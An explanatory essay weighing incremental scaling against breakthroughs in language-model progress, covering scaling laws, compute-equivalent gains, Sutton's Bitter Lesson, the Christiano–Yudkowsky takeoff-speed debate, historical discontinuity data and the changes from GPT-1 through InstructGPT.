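# Incremental versus breakthrough progress in AI research: the case for iterative scaling of language models

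## What counts as an incremental gain and what counts as a breakthrough

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Language models have improved greatly since 2018, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit the gradual scaling and refinement of systems that already worked, while others credit a few discoveries, chiefly the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind every GPT model, and the later practice of training models to reason at length before they answer.

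Both camps can claim GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, as support. It was about 100 times larger than GPT-2, from the year before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its design as the same as GPT-2's except for one change to how the network uses earlier text. Yet GPT-3 could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 did poorly at best. Researchers who met in October 2020 to discuss it found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger network and more text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021). The disagreement over cases like this is partly about the facts and partly about what "incremental" and "breakthrough" mean.

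### How a language model learns

Training starts with a large body of text, which software splits into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts the average at about four tokens for every three English words. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. A learning algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it would have given that token a higher probability. This process repeats throughout training, which for GPT-3 covered 300 billion tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the next token in the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of "the cat jumped on the", from which a reader can already infer a good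 deal about the next word.

Loss is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. Researchers measure it on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains what different levels of loss mean, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. A model that has learned only how common each letter is gets down to about 5, and one that has learned which words exist reaches 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. From there, even important improvements lower the loss only slightly. For example, always matching "Janelle" with "she" instead of guessing the pronoun lowers it by less than 0.02 bits. People score about 0.7. Branwen argues that the remaining gap consists of mistakes about causes, facts and intentions, so a model that closed it would have to get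 those right. The essay also lists reasons for doubt, for instance that closing the gap might take more text than exists.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. It rises with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Scaling laws are equations, fitted to many training runs, that give loss as a function of parameters, data or compute.

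Pre-training is next-token training on a large body of text. Developers follow it with post-training, adjusting the model with worked examples, human judgements of its answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Post-training used to be cheap. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the fine-tuning they surveyed cost less than 1% of the original training. In 2024 companies began to enlarge this stage too, using reinforcement learning to make models write out chains of reasoning. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the change in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) as a new kind of scaling on top of the old one. "Scaling" can therefore mean more pre-training, more reinforcement learning or both, and a claim about its limits should specify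 which.

### New methods, jumps and surprises

People who call a model a breakthrough may mean that its method was new, that its measured performance jumped above the earlier trend, or that nobody could have predicted the gain. A model often meets some of these criteria but not others.

GPT-3's arithmetic was a surprising result from an old method. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared models of the same family at different sizes. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Yet when Brown and colleagues extended the known trend in loss by two orders of magnitude of compute, they saw at most a slight departure from it. The same models were therefore on trend by one measure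 and far off it by another. Ganguli and colleagues compare the two measures to weather and climate, because a single day varies far more than a seasonal average, and a single skill is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. Branwen knew of nobody who had forecast quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did.

A Chinese company released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its engineers improved the memory that a model keeps of the text so far, and further developed a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Amodei called these genuine innovations but still judged the model an expected point on an existing curve. He reasoned that if the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, a model built a year after the leading American ones should cost three to four times less. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat weaker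 than those models, by a factor of perhaps two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

The fourfold rate is a guess by Amodei, who runs a competitor. The same essay mentions a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which covers only improved algorithms. At that rate, the normal saving would be little more than threefold, and an eightfold saving would look like a jump. Whether a saving counts as incremental therefore depends on the rate of progress the analyst assumes.

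### Definitions and a common unit

An incremental gain comes from enlarging or modestly changing a method that already works. A breakthrough is a new method that yields a large gain that enlarging or tuning the old method would not have given at similar cost. The condition about cost matters for cases like the Transformer. Branwen suspects that recurrent networks, the older design that processes text one token at a time, would also have worked with enough compute, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. Even if that is right, the Transformer counts as a breakthrough if matching it with recurrent networks would have cost more than anyone could have spent.

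A discontinuity is a jump in measured performance well above what the earlier trend predicted, whatever method produced it. The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention takes it to 800, which is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

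Famous inventions can fall short of this standard. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the boom in neural networks, mislabelled 16.4% of pictures in a 2012 competition, while every other entrant from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25%. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts nevertheless found no discontinuity of more than ten years. The threshold is harder to meet when the trend is steep. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about a million. A field moving that fast can include large inventions without a discontinuity, so the absence of one is weak evidence that all the progress was incremental.

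To compare methods directly, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Suppose the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^21. The gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues adopted the measure because test scores do not compare well with one another; ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a knowledge test. Their procedure has four steps:

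1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance.
2. Record the performance of a model with the same compute and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring the unimproved method up to that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Gains multiply if the improvements do not interfere with one another, so a twofold gain followed by a fivefold gain makes a tenfold gain. Analysts therefore usually divide credit among improvements on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts as twice a tenfold gain.

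The size of a gain depends on the task and the amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI post-trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers alongside LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led the field before them. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. For some inventions, then, no single figure describes the gain, because it grows as developers use more compute.

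### What each side claims, and what would refute it

The strong form of the case for iteration is that enlarging known methods is enough. Branwen argues that once researchers have a design that scales, they can keep training larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict varied data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar claim in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then add about the same amount of intelligence. Even this position requires some invention, because researchers must first find the design that scales.

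The clearest evidence against the strong form would be a loss curve that flattens while compute keeps rising. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this test easy to state but rather uninteresting, because people care about abilities and only indirectly about loss. The claim that new abilities will keep emerging is harder to refute. If its supporters don't specify which ability will appear and at what scale, they can always blame a failure on the model being too small. A fair test requires specifying the ability and the compute budget in advance. The strong form would then fail if models within that budget lacked the ability and a new method supplied it with little compute.

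The weak form is that most gains come from scaling up and many modest changes, with large inventions rare. Amodei estimates that the changes leading companies find often bring improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and occasionally about tenfold. It takes about thirteen of the smallest changes to match one of the largest, so which kind contributes more depends on how often each occurs. Our World in Data takes a similar position, attributing "a lot of" recent improvement to larger systems but also giving scientific advances a role. Because the weak form allows for large inventions, it makes a definite claim only if it limits their share of the total gain, say to less than half on a logarithmic scale.

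People who credit breakthroughs for AI progress can accept that scaling works. On this view, a few inventions made scaling effective, and some important abilities will not arrive without more inventions. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim about the past. They reconstructed the gains from better pre-training methods up to 2023 and attributed 88% of them, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

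That counts against any version of the weak form that concerns methods alone, but less against the version that includes enlargement. The two changes together amount to a gain of about 1,000-fold, whereas raw training compute grew about 10-million-fold over roughly a decade, according to an earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The correction to the balance contributed only 3.7-fold and looks more like tuning than invention. The Transformer's share, 352-fold, is an extrapolation from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and much of that advantage would not have appeared if companies had not kept raising their budgets.

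Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that iterative scaling produced much of the recent progress but argues that future progress will require something more. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that came between two ages of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He later clarified that existing techniques would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). In his view, models need to learn more efficiently, as people do.

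Researchers could test the historical part of this view by removing the supposed inventions and retraining at the same large scale. A small loss in performance would count against it. The forecast would be less credible if scaling up and tuning present methods, with nothing else added, produced a model that learned new skills from about as little experience as a person needs.

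## Arguments from theory and from the history of other technologies

Much of the case for iteration comes from general reasoning about how AI and other technologies advance. The arguments support different conclusions, partly because some are about the method behind an advance and others about how suddenly performance rises.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known short statement of the case for scale, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far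 more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others.

Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

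These cases support scaling, but they are poor evidence that progress is incremental. The speech researchers replaced their old systems with a different kind instead of enlarging them. Sutton writes that "breakthrough progress eventually arrives" through scaling search and learning. Even modern vision networks keep some built-in structure, notably convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole picture. The history fits a pattern in which researchers occasionally switch to a method that scales and then spend years enlarging it. That pattern is closer to the weak form of the case for iteration than to the strong form.

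Sutton also chose fields in which computation won, without counting the general methods that failed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue. Sutton gives no way to identify those problems in advance. A researcher could also lose by betting on scale too early. Branwen, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up to the 2020 essay, recalls older papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and computing power it needed. Small adjustments to existing image networks surpassed them.

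### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen's original essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, adds a possible explanation of why larger networks learn general rules instead of memorising more. Branwen pictures a large network as containing a vast number of small candidate solutions. Early in training, the candidates that memorise do best, because a table of a few thousand sums, for instance, takes up less of the network than a procedure for addition. As the training text supplies more sums, the table becomes too large for the network, and the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict the answers. A larger network has room for such procedures, and larger, more varied data force training to find them.

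This account would explain why GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in its input and GPT-2 mostly could not. But Branwen offers it as a suggestion about questions researchers still debate, and it does not give the model size at which any particular ability should appear.

The essay also shows how expensive it would be to rely on larger models alone. On the curve that Branwen uses, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.048, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 10%. A thousandfold increase would take GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24 per token. If people make half as many errors as GPT-3, matching them would take about 2.2 million times its compute, which would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020. Branwen calls this extrapolation irresponsible, and the assumption about people is a guess. The cost would fall to around $1 billion by 2038 if the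 cost of a given level of performance keeps halving every 16 months. That rate includes gains from better methods as well as cheaper hardware, so even this route to human-level prediction depends on improving methods as well as enlarging models.

Branwen has since argued, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024), that computing power also produces the inventions. Branwen says that researchers make many discoveries through trial and error but present them in papers as products of insight. A small change in design can decide whether a network works at all, and researchers who can make only a few attempts often give up too soon. Branwen's example is the residual network, a design that transformed the field in 2015. According to Branwen, a version published in 1988 worked, but only at a scale too small to be useful.

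If that is right, some credit for later inventions belongs to cheaper computing. But a researcher with plenty of compute still had to find the design, so the inventions may still have been necessary. In 2022 Branwen expected at least one major surprise within two years, citing diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. No one had predicted their rise to dominance from 2020.

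Another objection is that the supply of text will run out. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a dialogue between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper reliably would need about 100,000 times more data than seems to be available, and argues that a new network design could fill the gap only if it brought a larger improvement than the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The believer replies that engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics, and that chip makers have repeatedly overcome obstacles that seemed likely to end Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

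The sceptic also said that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Reasoning training has since weakened that objection, but it is a different kind of training, so its success does not show that more pre-training would have been enough.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a more general reason to expect gradual progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse AGI would also be almost as useful, so investors would have reason to pay for it. The world would therefore see very powerful AI before it saw incredibly powerful AI.

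The argument depends on people actually trying to build the next version. Shortly before GPT-3, Microsoft had built Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as GPT-2 and a tenth as many as GPT-3. So a slightly worse version of GPT-3 did exist, at least in size. Yet Branwen noted that nobody else had trained a model larger than Turing-NLG five months after GPT-3's announcement. With so few organisations willing to pay for the next step, a single company's budget could determine how large that step was.

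Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed Christiano's inference in exchanges published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that one can nearly always find a precursor, but denied that the precursor must have had nearly the same effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. For example, the prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not just slower aeroplanes.

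Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces on average *k* neutrons in the next generation, so that after *n* generations the number of neutrons has multiplied by *k* to the power *n*. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. A 0.2% change in *k* therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the interval between them could be a month or even an hour.

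The example of the first reactor shows that a small change can have a sudden effect when it pushes a process that feeds on its own output past a threshold. It does not show whether AI research has such a threshold, or that crossing one requires a new insight. The reactor's builders reached the threshold by enlarging and adjusting a pile they already had.

The two men also disagreed about human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but far less than 10% of humans' impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. He thought a process improves smoothly on the measure it optimises but can change abruptly on others. Because AI developers will aim for usefulness, he expected it to rise steadily. Yudkowsky countered that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so whatever evolution was selecting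 for, a small change to a brain evidently opened up many new abilities at once.

GPT-3 is some evidence for Christiano's distinction. Its loss, which training directly reduces, stayed close to trend, while its arithmetic, which nobody had specifically trained it to do, improved abruptly.

Supporters of scaling also cite this evolutionary example. Branwen says human brains are much like enlarged primate brains, and Patel cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. On this reading, evolution found a design that scaled well and then enlarged it. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that abilities can jump, but not whether a better design or a larger brain caused the jump.

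Yudkowsky also used examples from AI, such as AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. He said it contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go performance. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a later exchange, Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and asked whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump on a chart of chess-engine quality over time. Such a chart can show how large a jump was, but not how many ideas went into it.

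AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could be called iteration because of its components or a breakthrough because of its results. Yudkowsky attributed its unexpectedly strong performance to many components, most of which probably had precedents, that only DeepMind knew how to combine.

### Why a smooth trend fits both accounts

Suppose that one laboratory makes ten improvements a year, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.12, for a combined yearly gain of 1.12^10, or about 3.1. A second laboratory makes a single improvement a year, with a gain of 3.1. After one, two and three years, both laboratories have total gains of about 3.1, 9.6 and 30. Yearly measurements therefore show the same trend for both, although one laboratory improves in small steps and the other in large ones.

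More frequent measurements would help tell the two laboratories apart. Halfway through the first year, the first laboratory would have a gain of about 1.8, while the second would have either 1 or 3.1. This is harder with real models because a new release usually combines many changes. Removing one improvement and measuring how much of the gain is lost would also help. On a logarithmic scale, that would undo a tenth of the year's progress in the first laboratory and all of it in the second.

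The example assumes that the large improvements arrive at regular intervals. If they came at random, averaging one a year, about 37% of years would have none and 26% would have two or more. Progress would grow by a factor of 1 (no gain) in the former and at least 9.6 in the latter. Small improvements arriving at random, averaging ten a year, would produce a much steadier trend. About three years in four would have between 7 and 13 of them, for a yearly gain of between 2.2 and 4.4. A steady trend is therefore some evidence against rare, randomly timed breakthroughs as the main source of progress, but it cannot rule them out.

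Aggregate figures can also hide large inventions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* shows historical British GDP as a smooth exponential curve with no visible break at the Industrial Revolution, and presents this as support for Christiano. Yet the period included major inventions such as the steam engine, whose effects spread gradually through a large economy. Measured trends in AI capability can hide breakthroughs in the same way, because they combine many tasks, several companies and rapid growth in compute.

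### How often other technologies jumped

To find out how common sudden advances are, researchers at AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). The researchers also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, as Discover reported. They then measured each jump in years of earlier progress, as described above.

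*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, and another five clearly produced between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' full count was 88 discontinuities from 63 events, and 39 of those discontinuities exceeded a century. These figures imply that the researchers considered the results robust for only 15 of the 63 events.

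| Technology and measure | Jumps found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early nuclear weapons | About 6,000 years of progress | Discover |
| High-temperature superconductors, from 1986 | More than 100 years | Discover |
| Speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic | At least seven of more than 10 years, two of them more than 100 | AI Impacts |
| Size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, 1637–1876 | Eleven by tonnage and six by displacement, each of 10 to 100 years | AI Impacts |
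| US deaths from syphilis, 1916–2015 | None of more than 10 years, even with penicillin | AI Impacts |

The warship result depends on the trend assumed for earlier progress. The jumps appear in both measures if the trend is linear or exponential, but disappear if it is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. The choice of trend mattered in the same way for DeepSeek-V3.

The study gives a rough base rate for large, clear jumps, which were uncommon even in a collection made up largely of technologies that had looked likely to contain them. AI Impacts therefore treats its result as a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities occur in similar trends. The result is hard to convert into a yearly probability because the histories differ greatly in length; the one for warships covers 239 years. Still, someone who knew nothing else about a forthcoming AI system should not expect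 it to be a century ahead of its trend.

The study cannot identify the cause of a particular advance, because the researchers measured jumps in performance and not the novelty of methods. Penicillin was a new kind of treatment, but syphilis deaths declined without a discontinuity, while a navy can set a record for ship size by spending more on a familiar design. Researchers therefore need evidence from language models themselves to find out whether GPT-3's abilities came from its size or from the Transformer.

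### Research effort behind a steady trend

Smooth progress can also give a misleading impression of how easy it is to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They applied this accounting to various industries, products and firms, and found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Moore's Law is their best-known case. Chip density kept doubling at the same rate, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so growth per researcher must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

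This qualifies Sutton's argument, in which he treats much greater computing power as inevitable. Computing power has grown because companies and governments kept putting more effort into increasing it. Steady progress in language models may similarly depend on rapidly growing budgets, and might slow if the budgets stopped growing.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the economists' definition of productivity, which compares percentage growth with the number of researchers. If a team always adds 1,000 components to a chip, that is 100% growth on a chip with 1,000 components but 0.1% on a chip with a million. The team's measured productivity falls a thousandfold, although it adds the same number of components. The percentage measure is reasonable for chips because Moore's Law is a claim about doubling. It would make much less sense for a test score with a ceiling of 100%, so the choice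 of measure matters when someone applies the method to AI.

Bloom and colleagues also counted researchers but did not sort their ideas by size. An 18-fold increase in effort could have produced more small refinements, or a few large inventions that each needed a much bigger team.

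## The record from GPT-1 to GPT-4: what each model kept and what it changed

Readers can judge how big each new idea in OpenAI's GPT series was, because until 2022 the company published detailed accounts of what it changed from one model to the next. The figures below come from OpenAI's papers.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training compute | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | Over 7,000 books | Not stated | A Transformer replaced the LSTM in an existing training method |
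| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 8 million web documents | A few times 10^21 FLOP | 13 times larger; attempted tasks without fine-tuning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Over 100 times larger; learned tasks from examples in the prompt |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | As GPT-3, plus tens of thousands of prompts | For the largest, 5 × 10^21 FLOP on top of GPT-3's | Training on human preferences |
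| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | Public and licensed data, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | Accepts images; other changes undisclosed |

### Attention before the Transformer

The Transformer grew out of work on machine translation. Early neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and the other generated the translation from that list. The list was too small to hold everything in a long sentence. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck with the mechanism now called attention, according to *The Story of Attention's Development*, a summary of a history by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

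Attention is a weighted average whose weights depend on the text. Before the network writes each word of the translation, it computes a score *s* for every word of the source sentence. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word *i* = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all source words *j*)

Finally, it multiplies the numbers that represent each source word by that word's weight and adds up the results. When a trained network is about to write the French word "chat", for example, most of the weight should fall on "cat".

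The Transformer followed in 2017. Its central component, attention, was already three years old. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, stresses that the Transformer's inventors took this existing mechanism and built a network that was in some sense "all attention". The new step was to drop recurrence and rely on attention alone. This lets a Transformer process all the tokens of a training passage at once instead of one at a time, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

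### GPT-1: a Transformer in an existing method

In 2018, researchers usually trained a language system for one task at a time on examples labelled by people, which were scarce for many tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues first trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on labelled examples of a particular task. Three passes through these examples were enough for most tasks.

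GPT-1's two-stage method of pre-training a language model and then fine-tuning it already existed. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le used it in 2015, and Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder used it in 2018 for ULMFiT. Radford and colleagues named these as the closest earlier work. Both earlier systems used LSTMs and concentrated on classifying text. ELMo, also from 2018, began with a pre-trained language model too, but its developers fed that model's internal representations into a separate network for each task. GPT-1's version of the Transformer, which sees only the tokens before the one it is predicting, also came from earlier work, a paper on generating Wikipedia articles.

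For GPT-1, OpenAI replaced the LSTM used by Dai, Le, Howard and Ruder with a Transformer, and showed that a single network could then handle many kinds of task with hardly any changes. The team adapted an earlier technique to write each task as one sequence of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question to each possible answer, scored each combination with the model and picked the highest-scoring answer.

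GPT-1 beat the best earlier result on 9 of 12 datasets. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 72.8 against a previous best of 68.9. It improved on earlier results by 8.9 percentage points on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, but by only 1.5 points on a large test of logical inference. On a small inference dataset, it scored 56.0%, below an earlier system's 61.7%. According to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), language systems soon outpaced GLUE and then quickly reached human level on SuperGLUE, its harder successor.

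Radford and colleagues also ran ablations, changing one component at a time. The full model averaged 74.7 across eight tasks. Without pre-training the average dropped to 59.9, and with an LSTM instead of a Transformer it dropped to 69.1. By this measure, pre-training, which OpenAI had inherited from earlier work, mattered more than twice as much as the switch to the Transformer. The comparison between networks is rough, however, because the LSTM had only one layer and later experiments found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

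The team also tested the model on tasks without fine-tuning it. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance on these tasks rose steadily during pre-training, which suggested that a model picks up useful skills just by learning to predict text.

### GPT-2: tasks without fine-tuning

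OpenAI's next paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), centred on tests of this kind. The researchers kept most of GPT-1's design. They rearranged the steps that keep the network's internal values within a workable range, adjusted its starting values to suit its greater depth, and enlarged its vocabulary to 50,257 tokens. They also doubled the text the model could take into account, from 512 tokens to 1,024. The largest of their four models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest was equivalent to GPT-1.

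The team changed the training text from books to web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points of approval from other users. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, that people had in effect screened for quality.

The researchers gave the model a task by writing it as text and letting the model continue. They requested a summary by adding "TL;DR:" after an article. For translation, they supplied several pairs of English and French sentences, then an English sentence with no translation. Bryan McCann and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a single model could learn many tasks written out as text, but they trained it on labelled examples of those tasks. Radford and colleagues argued that ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then translates it.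 A model good enough at predicting such pages would have to learn the task.

GPT-2 set records on 7 of 8 standard tests of text prediction without training on any of them. It did poorly on practical tasks. Its summaries scored barely better on the usual automatic measure than three sentences picked at random from the article. It correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions, while systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%. But it answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest model did, which suggested that size was a major reason for the low scores.

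GPT-2's French translation results surprised the researchers, who had removed non-English pages from the training text. They searched the remaining text and found only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 1/500 of what earlier projects had used to learn translation without paired texts. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating from French into English. This beat several earlier systems, though the best had scored 33.5.

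### GPT-3: the same method with a hundred times the compute

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as a relatively straightforward enlargement of GPT-2. They doubled the text window again, to 2,048 tokens, and changed some of the network's layers so that each token attends only to part of the preceding text. Most of the new training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To improve its quality, they filtered the archive with a classifier trained to recognise pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. They also sampled their best sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered archive.

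Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 without several recent methods that had improved other groups' models, such as training a model to use the text on both sides of a gap or to predict words in random order. They thought it very likely that such methods would improve GPT-3, but they kept the simpler design, partly to limit the complexity of building so large a model. Little of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 therefore came from the new training methods of 2018 to 2020.

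The main experiment in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gave GPT-3 tasks in three ways, without adjusting its parameters: with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. With many examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 29.9% of a set of factual questions, compared with 4.1% for GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 71.2%, above the 68.0% of a system that was fine-tuned for the task and could search a store of documents.

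GPT-3 scored below specialised systems on some tasks. On reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams, it scored 46.8%, whereas GPT-1, with about 1,500 times fewer parameters, had scored 57.4% after fine-tuning on such questions. GPT-3's advance was that it needed little preparation for each task, which a table of best scores on that exam would not have shown.

The value of giving examples also depended on model size. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Presenting this as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with worked examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. Researchers who had tried the technique only on small models could reasonably have given it up.

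### InstructGPT and ChatGPT: training on human preferences

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. Asked what a certain list in a piece of computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, corrected this behaviour in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such responses.
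2. The contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. Using another 31,000 prompts, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs would score well with the reward model.

The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's output 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. These two models differed only in InstructGPT's extra training, so the gain cannot have come from size or network design. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the extra training, which used about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training, did more to make the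 model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

That conclusion applies to the requests OpenAI's customers made and to the tastes of the people who judged the answers. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of a few individuals. But the first version of the training made the model worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the third step. Preference training therefore made GPT-3 much easier to use without adding greatly to its abilities.

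This method built on three earlier projects. In 2017, Paul Christiano, whose argument for gradual progress appears above, led work that used human preferences to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI researchers applied the idea to writing style in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues followed the procedure of the 2019 and 2020 projects, and their contribution was to apply it to the full variety of requests customers sent.

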